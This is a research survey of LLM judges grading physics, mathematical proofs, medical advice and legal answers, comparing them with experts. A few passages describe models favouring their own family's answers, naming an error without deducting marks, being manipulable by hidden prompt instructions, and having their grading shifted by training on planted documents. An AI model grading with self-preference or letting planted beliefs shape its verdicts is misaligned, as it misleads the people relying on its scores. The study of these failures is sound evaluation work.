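Most of the known grader errors came from programs with fixed rules. On one PHYBench problem, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the program gave the answer no credit. An LLM judge would probably have treated them as equal.

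LLM judges still made some mistakes of this kind. One question in HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, asked for the force between the ends of a polymer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a general formula and then the simpler form for small distances, which matched the answer key except for a minus sign showing that the force was attractive. The judge marked it wrong. Grader errors accounted for only 4 of the 98 rejected answers on this benchmark, but only 12 of the 98 involved a sound question and key, so the judge was wrong in 4 of the 12 rejections that tested it fairly.

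One of the wrong keys gave −√2 as the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), in a question about the angles between stars. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither part of the fraction can be negative, and the fraction can't be either. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer, 2 − √2, was correct. A judge that relies on the key will mark this answer wrong no matter how good the explanation is.

The higher scores don't all have the same cause. For HLE-Physics, Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, leaving 116 of the original 202. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score was equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers. If nearly all of these were on the remaining questions, removing the faulty ones alone would raise its score to 82% (95.5 / 116), so the removal could explain the whole increase. On PHYBench, the same calculation gives only 30%, so the rise to 90% must come mainly from replacing the grader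 with an LLM judge.

On CritPt, a set of research-style problems, most of the gap also came from the evaluation. Before the experts changed any wording, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems they reviewed. The experts worked out their own solutions because they had no access to the official ones.

On the four benchmarks where Ansari and colleagues could separate grader errors, they reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt. They could therefore find correct answers that the grader had failed, but not wrong answers that it had passed, so the audit cannot show whether the grader was too lenient.

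The experts also disagreed about where the fault lay. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and reached different conclusions on 56 (29%), which a third reviewer then settled. In 34 cases, one blamed the question or answer key and the other blamed the grader. The other 22 disagreements were about whether the solver was at fault, so the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol made few real mistakes is more reliable than the exact split between the other two causes.

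### Refereeing research proofs

A new result in research mathematics has no answer key, and even specialists can find a proof hard to check. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on unpublished problems that human mathematicians have already solved. Its organisers did not grade the first round. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes thousands of pages of worthless output from that round. Models would exaggerate what a published theorem proved or hide a serious mistake in a tedious calculation. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's attempts seemed likely to be correct until experts and others criticised it.

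In the second round, described in Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), two or three referees read each proof without knowing who had written it. They gave one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that such judgments are subjective and experts must repeat the work for every new system. Their own benchmark uses machine-checked proofs instead. A single verdict also leaves the reason for it unclear, since a proof might need major revisions because it is wrong, because nobody can follow it, or because it fails to credit earlier work.

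First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, thirty experts met in October 2026 to grade five systems' solutions to ten problems, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Each score ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it averaged at least 0.5 for correctness. Wrong proofs could get negative scores, so a system did better to submit nothing than a wrong proof.

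ProofCouncil, a system that combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, solved nine of the ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself. MerLean, which is also built on OpenAI models, solved four, and Anthropic's Siege solved three. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

The separate scores showed weaknesses that a count of correct proofs would not show. About a third of ProofCouncil's ten solutions got negative scores for exposition, but only one was incorrect, so at least two correct solutions were badly written. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Researchers can therefore compare a judge with these referees on each quality separately.

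Judges can recognise some aspects of quality besides correctness. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) had six models score proofs written for Mathlib, a shared library of machine-checked mathematics. The proofs were already known to be valid, so the models assessed qualities such as structure and the use of existing results. Each of the 218 items paired a version that reviewers had sent back for revision with the one they finally accepted. The judges preferred the accepted version in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for suggesting improvements, but even the best judge disagreed with the reviewers about one time in five.

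### Proof judges in late 2026

*QEDBench*, the *Open Proof Corpus* and *GTBench* tested judges that newer models have overtaken. Claude Fable 5's leniency rate of 27% in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues is better than GPT-5.2 Pro's 38% on university proofs, but the tasks were too different to show how much of the improvement came from the model.

The third First Proof round offers some indirect evidence about newer models, because deciding whether to submit a proof involves judging it. GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten of its proofs, although three were not good enough to count as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit five proofs. Two of the five it did submit also fell short. These numbers are tiny, and they concern systems assessing their own work.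 Most judges in the *Open Proof Corpus* did worse at this than at assessing other models' proofs.

ProofCouncil's two extra correct solutions suggest that more checking and more attempts can help. But ProofCouncil cost $1,888 for the ten problems, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. The results don't show how much of the gain came from better judging and how much from having more proofs to choose from.

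*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned referee reports from the second First Proof round into a small benchmark that directly tests judges on research proofs. It contains 16 proofs and 24 labelled errors, and the labels let researchers check whether a judge found the right error. But only three of the proofs are correct, so a single mistaken rejection would raise a judge's harshness rate by 33 percentage points. The benchmark also includes only proofs on which the referees agreed, which probably leaves out some of the hardest cases.

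Some reported grades of research proofs don't assess the reasoning. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes running another system on the ten problems from the third round. A language model graded the results by comparing the statements the system reached with the published answers, and the paper makes clear that this was not a review of the proofs.

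There is good reason to use a late-2026 judge to search a research proof for possible errors, which a referee can then confirm or dismiss. There is much less evidence for accepting a proof because the judge found no errors. Even in the best university-level results, a strong judge passed many flawed proofs, and research proofs have more places where an error can go unnoticed.

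## Judges and experts in medicine and law

Good doctors can treat the same patient differently, and good lawyers can reach opposite conclusions about the same case, so a grader can't fail an explanation just because it differs from the expected one. Omissions are also harder to spot than in a proof. A treatment plan that ignores a patient's allergy reads just as well as one for a patient without allergies. Professionals also learn some standards at work that they rarely write down, such as how much to tell a frightened patient or how many marks to deduct for a missing citation.

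### Specialists and GPT-4 compare advice

In an early study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared specialists with an LLM judge. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in each pair from their own field and gave reasons. GPT-4, acting as judge, also chose and gave reasons, while groups of lay people gave only an overall choice.

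| Agreement between | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 prompted to act as an expert, and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

The four points gained by prompting GPT-4 to act as an expert amount to one question in 25. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 sided with lay people because developers mostly train models on lay people's preferences. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

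The specialists noticed harm that GPT-4 often overlooked. A dietitian rejected an answer about the ketogenic diet because a person with diabetes needed to hear about the diet's dangers. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The psychologist explained that patients who read such advice can arrive with a fixed and mistaken idea of themselves. The reasons GPT-4 gave mostly repeated details from the answers and the instructions.

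Other remarks depended on professional habit. One psychologist preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and a long one could cause needless worry. GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. When the prompt told it to act as a psychologist, its agreement with the specialists on clarity fell from 70% to 40%, although this category had only about ten questions. Like the specialists, though, GPT-4 favored answers that send the reader to a professional.

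GPT-4's stated reasons are weaker evidence than the agreement rates. It gave them only after choosing an answer, when prompted in a follow-up message, so they may not reflect why it made that choice.

### A thyroid case, line by line

At Stanford, a general physician can send a written question to a specialist, who answers from the patient's records without seeing the patient. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 draft answers to such questions. LLM judges then decided whether each draft agreed with the specialist's answer.

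One example in the judges' prompt concerns a patient with an underactive thyroid who takes 100 micrograms of levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone, daily. TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, rises when the body has too little thyroid hormone. The patient's TSH is 33.03, and a normal result is roughly between 0.4 and 4. The specialist advised repeating the blood tests now and adjusting the dose afterwards. The AI answer was to raise the dose to 125 micrograms and repeat the tests in four to six weeks.

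A careful lay reader can see that these answers conflict, because one puts the test first and the other puts the new dose first. The AI could also have given this (invented) explanation: "The TSH of 3.3 is high. A high TSH means too little thyroid hormone, so the dose is too low."

| Flaw | What reveals it | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The TSH is 33.03, not 3.3 | The question | A careful lay reader |
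| A TSH of 3.3 would not be high | The normal range | Anyone who knows the range or looks it up |
| The dose may be adequate if the patient is missing tablets, or taking them with iron or calcium, which reduce absorption | Knowledge of the treatment | A doctor or pharmacist |
| The result may be out of date | Knowledge of when a repeat test is useful | A doctor |

The miscopied number is the most obvious flaw, but correcting it would not change the advice. Failing to ask whether the patient has been skipping tablets is more dangerous. A patient who had been skipping doses and then took the larger dose every day could get too much hormone, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. Nothing in the explanation contradicts the records, so a judge without medical knowledge has no reason to object.

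If the prompt includes the specialist's answer, a judge without this knowledge can detect the conflict but can't assess how much it matters. The specialist gave no reason for repeating the tests. Another doctor might defend asking about missed tablets and then raising the dose at once, but a judge that followed the prompt would still mark that advice as contradictory.

### How well the judges matched doctors

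Three physicians assessed 40 of the drafts in Wu and colleagues' study and judged by majority vote that 20 agreed with the specialist and 20 didn't. The best judge, DeepSeek R1, had a kappa of 0.75 with the majority vote. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.47 to 0.90, because there were so few cases.

Wu and colleagues compare this with kappas of 0.69 to 0.90 for the individual physicians. Those figures are too high because each physician was compared with a majority vote that included their own. Pairs of physicians agreed at 0.34, 0.57 and 0.59, while DeepSeek R1 agreed with the same three physicians at 0.55, 0.61 and 0.65. This comparison is fairer and favors DeepSeek R1, but 40 cases are too few to establish that it was more reliable than a physician.

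Wu and colleagues also tried splitting each draft into claims, about 25 on average, and checking each one against the specialist's answer. This did worse, with a kappa of 0.40. The physicians explained that one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided a case, but the method weighted all claims equally. A draft with 24 harmless, supported claims and one dangerous prescription would score 96%, well above the 80% needed to count as agreement.

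Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had experts and LLM judges score twelve models' explanations for medical questions. The questions came from MedThink-Bench, a test set of 500 questions from ten areas of medicine, each with step-by-step reasoning written by experts. When the judge had the experts' reasoning, its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model wrote the explanations. Without that reasoning, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.27.

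Without the experts' reasoning, the judge scored the twelve solvers far too high, giving them averages of 0.82 to 0.91 out of 1, while the experts gave them 0.45 to 0.76. Providing the experts' reasoning didn't correct this for every judge. On one solver's explanations, seven judges gave average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, but three small Llama models gave 0.70 to 0.89.

Judging with the experts' reasoning took 311 minutes, about 8% of the 3,708 minutes that human grading took. This comparison leaves out the time experts spent writing the reasoning.

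A high reasoning score also didn't mean that the answer was right. The experts gave their highest average score, 0.76, to MedGemma-27B, which answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 answered 69% correctly but scored lower for reasoning.

### A strict jury and its dangerous misses

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) averaged scores from Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 to form an "LLM Jury". Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 cases from South African public hospitals, agreed on their own diagnosis and reasoning, and then scored other diagnoses from 1 to 5. The jury scored the same diagnoses with the specialists' conclusions in its prompt. Other specialists re-scored 30 of them using the same material as the jury.

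| Quality | How far the jury scored below the original specialists | Rank correlation with them: jury | Rank correlation with them: re-scoring specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | 0.89 points | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Possible causes listed at admission | 1.30 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The jury graded more harshly than the specialists, but its ranking of the diagnoses was closer to theirs than their colleagues' rankings were. The figures for the colleagues' agreement with the specialists are very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.6 for reasoning.

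Rouillard and colleagues then corrected the jury's scale with isotonic regression, which replaces each jury score with the specialists' score that typically goes with it and never reverses the order of two scores. The correction removed the average difference, but the typical error on patient safety was still 1.3 points on a five-point scale. If the jury gives a safe and a dangerous diagnosis the same score, the two diagnoses will still have the same score after the correction.

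The study also counted dangerous misses, where the specialists gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and another grader scored it at least three points higher. The jury missed 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses and the re-scoring specialists missed 16.7%, though the second figure comes from very few cases. The jury probably missed fewer partly because it scores harshly, since a judge that scores most diagnoses about a point too low will rarely score a dangerous one three points too high. The 4.2% is for the jury's uncorrected scores, and the rate may be different for the corrected ones.

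At least one of the three models made a dangerous miss on eight diagnoses, and a majority did on five of these. In one case, the specialists were concerned because the patient was young and doctors manage a stroke differently in younger people. The jury's prompt didn't include the patient's age, so medical knowledge would not have helped. In another case, the specialists mistakenly marked a diagnosis as unsafe for omitting tuberculosis when it was on the list, an error that a careful lay reader could have caught.

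### Judges that never decline to answer

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and nine LLM judges to mark answers as correct or incorrect, or to abstain if they lacked the expertise. The answers came from their test set, MedQADE, which has 3,800 German questions, each a sentence with one gap, and five models' answers to each question.

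On the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded, Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest judge, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus. This was close to the average physician's kappa of 0.71 with the consensus of the other nine. But the answers were single words or short terms, and the judges could see a reference answer, so the result is weak evidence about grading a full clinical explanation.

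The physicians abstained more often on harder questions, with the median rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest group to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two best judges, never abstained in 19,000 answers. If a hospital gave the 800 answers in the hardest group to a physician with the median rate, the physician would abstain on about 110, which somebody else could then check. Gemini 3 Flash would judge all 800, with nothing to distinguish its mistakes from its correct verdicts.

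This is a safety problem, and the kappa figures don't show it, because Philipp and colleagues excluded abstentions. A physician's kappa covers only the answers that the physician felt able to grade. Two graders with the same kappa can therefore differ in whether they flag the cases they can't assess.

Abstaining more often wouldn't necessarily make a judge safer, because it needs to abstain where it is likely to be wrong. The study didn't measure whether the physicians or the models did so. Gemma 3 4B, the judge with the lowest kappa, abstained on 5.3% of the easiest group and 7.5% of the hardest, so its abstention rate depended little on difficulty. Philipp and colleagues also ran the judges with little or no reasoning before the verdict, which may have made them worse at detecting gaps in their knowledge.

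Four of the five judges that graded their own answers passed them more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Rouillard and colleagues found no clear sign of this self-preference in their jury.

### Marking legal arguments

Legal examiners disagree widely even about short exam answers. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a German study in which 23 examiners marked 15 answers by beginners on a scale of 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.5 points apart on average.

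*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reprints a Thai bar exam answer on which examiners disagreed widely. The answer reached the right conclusion but didn't name Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decided the case. One examiner gave it 1 mark for that reason. Another noticed the same omission but gave 7 marks because the reasoning implied the rule, and a third gave 8. Three LLM judges also flagged the omission and gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6.

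The graders had no difficulty finding the missing section, but they differed over how many marks to deduct for it, a convention that marking schemes often leave out. The judges' marks are very close to the examiners' average of 5.3, though no examiner gave a mark near it. A judge can therefore match an average closely without applying any one examiner's standard. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, argues that agreement is not enough, since a grading method must also apply a stated standard and justify the result.

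*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM judge with an official examining committee. Three models took the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. One part requires candidates to write a judgment. GPT-4o graded the models' judgments on eight criteria from the committee's documents, with 30 of the 100 points for legal provisions and 30 for analysis of the facts.

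None of the models passed the written part, and GPT-4o's evaluations often differed from the committee's. Karp and colleagues' description of the prompt mentions the criteria and scoring instructions but no reference judgment, so GPT-4o had to decide for itself whether a model had cited the right provisions. That was a lot to expect, since the newer GPT-4.1 got only 72% of the same exam's multiple-choice questions right without access to legal sources. However, the exam is a small test of GPT-4o as a judge, because only three models took it.

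Nagl and colleagues gave their judges much more help. German law students learn to state the rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and then conclude, in that order. For example, to show that someone committed theft by taking a bicycle, a student must define "property belonging to another" and then show that the bicycle belonged to someone else. Applying the rule to the facts is called subsumption. A judge with a rubric can check for this step, which an answer can skip and still read well.

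GPT-5.4-mini graded 45 solutions using a reference solution and a rubric of ten criteria. Three reviewers also graded each solution without knowing who had written it. GPT-5.4-mini's scores correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76, and its pass/fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60.

The judge was 10.8 points out of 100 away from the reviewers' average, while the highest and lowest reviews of a solution were 23.9 points apart. These figures aren't directly comparable, but three marks that span 23.9 points are, on average, 8 to 11 points from their mean, depending on where the middle one falls. So the judge was about as far from the average as a typical reviewer, or slightly farther.

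Nagl and colleagues also tested whether a judge could replace a reviewer. They compared each judge with the five reviewers in turn, counting a success when the judge matched the other reviewers' marks about as well as that reviewer did. A judge passed if it succeeded for at least half of the reviewers. On solutions written by people, with or without AI help, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed, succeeding for three of the five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded for two, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5 for at most one. With so few reviewers, even the two passes are uncertain.

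On solutions written by models, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded for none of the five, and the other judges also did worse. This matters because LLM judges mostly grade other models. One possible reason is that solutions by open-weight models, as Nagl and colleagues found, were often well organised but argued from the wrong legal rule. Noticing this error takes a lawyer's knowledge, unlike a failure to apply the rule to the facts, which a lay reader can notice.

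Lawyers can put some of their unwritten standards into words, but it takes work. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied passages meant to explain why the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. One expert and two computer methods each picked passages from the facts of ten cases. Another expert judged whether the passages supported that outcome and were sufficient to establish it, and the researchers compared three LLM judges' ratings with this expert's. Before the grading, four legal experts worked through twelve other decisions to agree on the guidelines, including what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion.

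That preparation makes the question clearer for both judges and experts. But a single person assigned the reference grades for all 30 sets of passages, as in Biskupski and Kleber's study.

### What separates the good results from the poor ones

The judges that came close to the experts all had an expert's answer or reasoning in the prompt. GPT-4 had neither in Szymanski and colleagues' comparison, and GPT-4o apparently had neither in the Polish exam. These two models were also among the oldest judges, so comparing the studies can't show whether the expert material or the use of a newer model brought judges closer to the experts.

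Zhou and colleagues' experiment better separates the effect of an expert's reference from that of the judge model's age, because they graded the same explanations with and without the experts' reasoning. Their judges date from 2025 or earlier, yet agreed well with the experts when given that reasoning. The reference therefore seems to explain more of the split than the model's age does. Newer judges may need less help, but none of these studies tested a late-2026 model on full explanations without a reference.

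Agreement also depends on the question judges are asked. Wu and colleagues' physicians agreed moderately about whether a draft conflicted with the specialist's answer. When they chose between two compatible answers, their agreement was slightly worse than chance, though in only 11 cases. Szymanski and colleagues asked for preferences, so some of GPT-4's disagreement with the specialists may come from the type of question. Narrower questions don't always help, since checking 25 separate claims gave poor results.

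Small samples make all these figures less certain, but they can raise agreement as easily as lower it, so they are a poor explanation for why judges with expert material consistently do better.

People can also grade legal answers without legal training if they have an expert's answer to compare them with. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded answers to questions about statutes and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. They didn't need legal expertise because they had the official answers and the relevant documents. Measured against their labels, the LLM judge had a leniency rate of 3% and a harshness rate of 15%. It was harsh partly because it rejected answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific.

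Solutions that depart from the expert's remain harder to grade. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, instructs judges to credit such departures only if they are legally sound, which a judge can't decide without knowing the law. Nagl and colleagues found that their judge's remaining disagreements with the reviewers were mostly about presentation and about solutions that reached their result in a different way from the reference solution.

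## Whether judges follow grading instructions

The medical and legal judges did better with an expert's answer in the prompt, but such material helps only if the judge uses it to grade. A judge has to interpret each criterion as its author meant it, assess each criterion separately, apply deductions and caps, follow the supplied standard even when it conflicts with the judge's own knowledge, and return a score that matches its stated reasons.

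A short invented example can go wrong at each of these points. The question is how far a stone falls in the first 3 seconds, and a pupil writes: "At the end its speed is 10 × 3 = 30. Its average speed is half of that, 15, because it speeds up. So it falls 15 × 3 = 45 metres." The rubric has four lines and 6 marks:

1. Method: finds the final speed and then the average speed (2 marks).
2. Reason: says that the average is half the final speed because the speed rises at a constant rate (2 marks).
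3. Answer: 45 metres, taking gravity as 10 m/s² (2 marks).
4. Deduct 1 mark if a speed has no unit. Then, if line 2 earned nothing, cap the total at 2.

The pupil earns 2 marks for the method and 2 for the answer, but none for the reason, because the average speed may not be half the final speed if something speeds up unevenly. Leaving out the units lowers the total to 3, and the cap lowers it to 2.

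| What the judge must do | How it can fail here | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| Read the criterion as meant | Accepts "because it speeds up" as the reason | 5 |
| Keep criteria apart | Gives 1 mark for the reason because the answer is right | 4 |
| Apply deductions and caps | Forgets the cap | 3 |
| Use the supplied standard | Takes gravity as 9.8, expects 44.1 metres and gives nothing for the answer | 1 |
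| Match the score to the reasons | Lists every fault, then gives 5 because the solution mostly works | 5 |

The total alone may not reveal a failure. A judge that forgot the deduction but applied the cap would also give 2.

### Grading against a false reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges grade by a reference answer that contradicts their own knowledge. They took short factual questions from four collections and replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Others were believable mistakes that GPT-5 wrote, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made of. The researchers kept only replacements that contradicted the judge's own knowledge.

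For each question, GPT-4o wrote one sentence giving the true answer and another giving the false one. The judge then graded both sentences twice, once against the true reference and once against the false one. The right grade depended only on whether the sentence matched the reference in the prompt, so the judge needed no knowledge of the subject.

The judges in the table below were between 85% and nearly 100% accurate when given the true references. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they lost when given the false ones. SciQ contains science questions, PopQA contains mostly "who" questions, and FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time.

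| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, believable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
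| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the drops to the judges relying on their own knowledge. The drops were larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. They were small for facts that change quickly, which a model is probably less certain about.

They also found that replacing the reference with the judge's own wrong answer hardly changed accuracy. They take this as further support, but if judges simply followed their own answers, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference, which contradicted those answers, than with the replacement. Perhaps the judges recognised the true answer when they saw it, or had little confidence in their own.

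The researchers tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. The table shows the accuracy it still lost, in percentage points.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, believable | PopQA, random | PopQA, believable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Explicit order to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with false references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
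| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Majority vote over step-by-step runs | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The explicit order included a warning that the reference might differ from GPT-4o's own knowledge and an instruction not to use that knowledge. This reduced the loss in every column, but most of it remained. Step-by-step reasoning helped with believable errors but made results much worse for random ones in science. In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the right answer was Shere Khan, then marked the sentence that matched the reference as wrong. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict on a random replacement into a wrong one, and found this kind of override in all of them.

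They conclude that the problem is a fundamental limitation of LLM judges that persists in more capable models. That is hard to accept, because GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every collection. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B also did far better than the ordinary one, although prompting GPT-4o to reason did not reliably fix the problem. Models trained to reason may be better at keeping the grading task separate from the question itself. Size still seems to matter, because a 4-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen 3 lost 40 points on SciQ with random references. The experiment didn't include any late-2026 models, but GPT-5's results give little reason to expect them to lose many points on answers this short.

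### Grading to a standard and finding the truth

A judge that rejects a false reference is arguably doing the right thing. Many of the physics answer keys that Ansari and colleagues reviewed were wrong, and a judge that followed a wrong key would fail a correct solution.

With random false references in science, GPT-4o rejected 86% of the sentences that matched the reference and also 86% of the true ones. It seems to have required an answer to be true and also agree with the reference, which hardly any answer could do. Its accuracy was 49.8%, almost what it would have got by rejecting everything. Qwen 2.5 72B came closer to grading on truth alone and passed 77% of the true answers, but it also passed 47% of the false ones.

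The prompt allowed only the grades "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so a judge that detected a wrong reference answer could report it only through the grade. A better prompt would have the judge grade against the reference answer and separately give any reason to think the reference is wrong.

A judge can be asked whether an explanation meets stated requirements or whether it is right. An examiner who has told pupils to take gravity as 10 m/s² needs the judge to grade against that value, or pupils who followed the instruction will lose marks. The judge should also grade against the reference when a question is about the law of a particular country in a particular year, or about a fact that changed after the judge's training. In the last case, the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. Somebody checking a research proof, a treatment plan or the answer key itself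 needs to know whether it is right, and shouldn't tell the judge to treat the reference as beyond question.

A judge can follow a standard without requiring answers to match the reference. *SoK* notes that in examination law an answer may legitimately differ from the reference. Judges given only a reference tend to mark down correct answers that the reference omits, according to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026).

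### Too little trust in the prompt, or too much

The simple remedy of making models rely more on the prompt can also do harm. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established the answer each model consistently gave to a question across several wordings. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. The researchers then varied the instructions about which source to use.

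GPT-5.2 sometimes relied on information it had been instructed not to use. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its own knowledge. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that matched that knowledge, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with one that plausibly contradicted it.

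This matters for grading because the explanation being graded is also part of the prompt. A judge checking a medical argument for errors needs to rely on its own knowledge when the argument makes confident false claims. Sun and colleagues also warn that a model that follows its prompt too readily is easier to manipulate with hidden instructions.

In a small direct test of judging, with 50 examples, the average kappa between GPT-4o and human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. One example asked whether a toothache can be treated at home and included a passage recommending motor oil and sandpaper. The reference answer was "yes". GPT-4o gave a failing grade to a response that agreed but repeated the passage's advice, because the advice was dangerous. That grade was wrong under the instructions, although the response would be unsafe to give to a patient.

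Sun and colleagues suggest that the bias may be worse in stronger judges, but they base this on GPT-5.2's results as a solver. GPT-5's small losses in the false-reference experiment suggest the opposite.

### Persuasive because true

Sometimes the grading standard concerns a quality other than truth, such as persuasiveness. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how persuasive an argument was, from 1 to 7. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, and praised the second for relying on evidence. Neither statement contains any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

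All 15 models in the study favoured claims they had learned to accept, by up to 3.4 points. On claims about harmful subjects, the average gap under one prompt was 0.8 points for Qwen 3 4B, 1.6 for GPT-4o mini and 2.5 for DeepSeek V3.2. The bias on harmful claims and misinformation persisted under all four prompts, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed with the claim. Such instructions made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions.

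"Persuasive" is an ambiguous word for this test. A reader who already knows that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19 will accept the second claim, so a model might reasonably call it persuasive. The models may have misread the criterion rather than failed to set their beliefs aside. The instruction to judge only the rhetoric should have made the criterion clear, but it is hard to know how well the models understood it.

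Zahraei and colleagues therefore created a belief about an invented person, Dr Soriel Anvik, so that there were no real facts for the model to know. After they trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, on about 1,000 documents praising Anvik, its rating of the bare sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect, raising its rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7. The average shifts were smaller, roughly 1 to 1.7 points, but they show that training a model to accept a claim can change how it grades arguments for that claim.

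The bias also appeared in essay marking. On harmful topics, Gemma 2 9B scored a well-written essay 3.4 points lower when the essay reached the conclusion the model rejected than when an essay with the same structure reached the opposite one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.24 points. A legal or ethical argument could likewise lose marks for an unpopular conclusion. Most of the named models are small or old, so the gap may be much larger or smaller for a current frontier judge.

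Models also sometimes acknowledge flaws in an answer without lowering the score enough. Zahraei and colleagues examined bare claims that had received 5 or more, and in 88% of these cases the model's written reasons acknowledged that evidence was missing. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes similar cases in real students' mathematics, where the judge named the student's key error but still gave too many marks. A user who read only the judge's comments would think it had graded these properly. Asking for better error detection wouldn't help, since the judge had already found the error but hadn't taken off enough marks for it.

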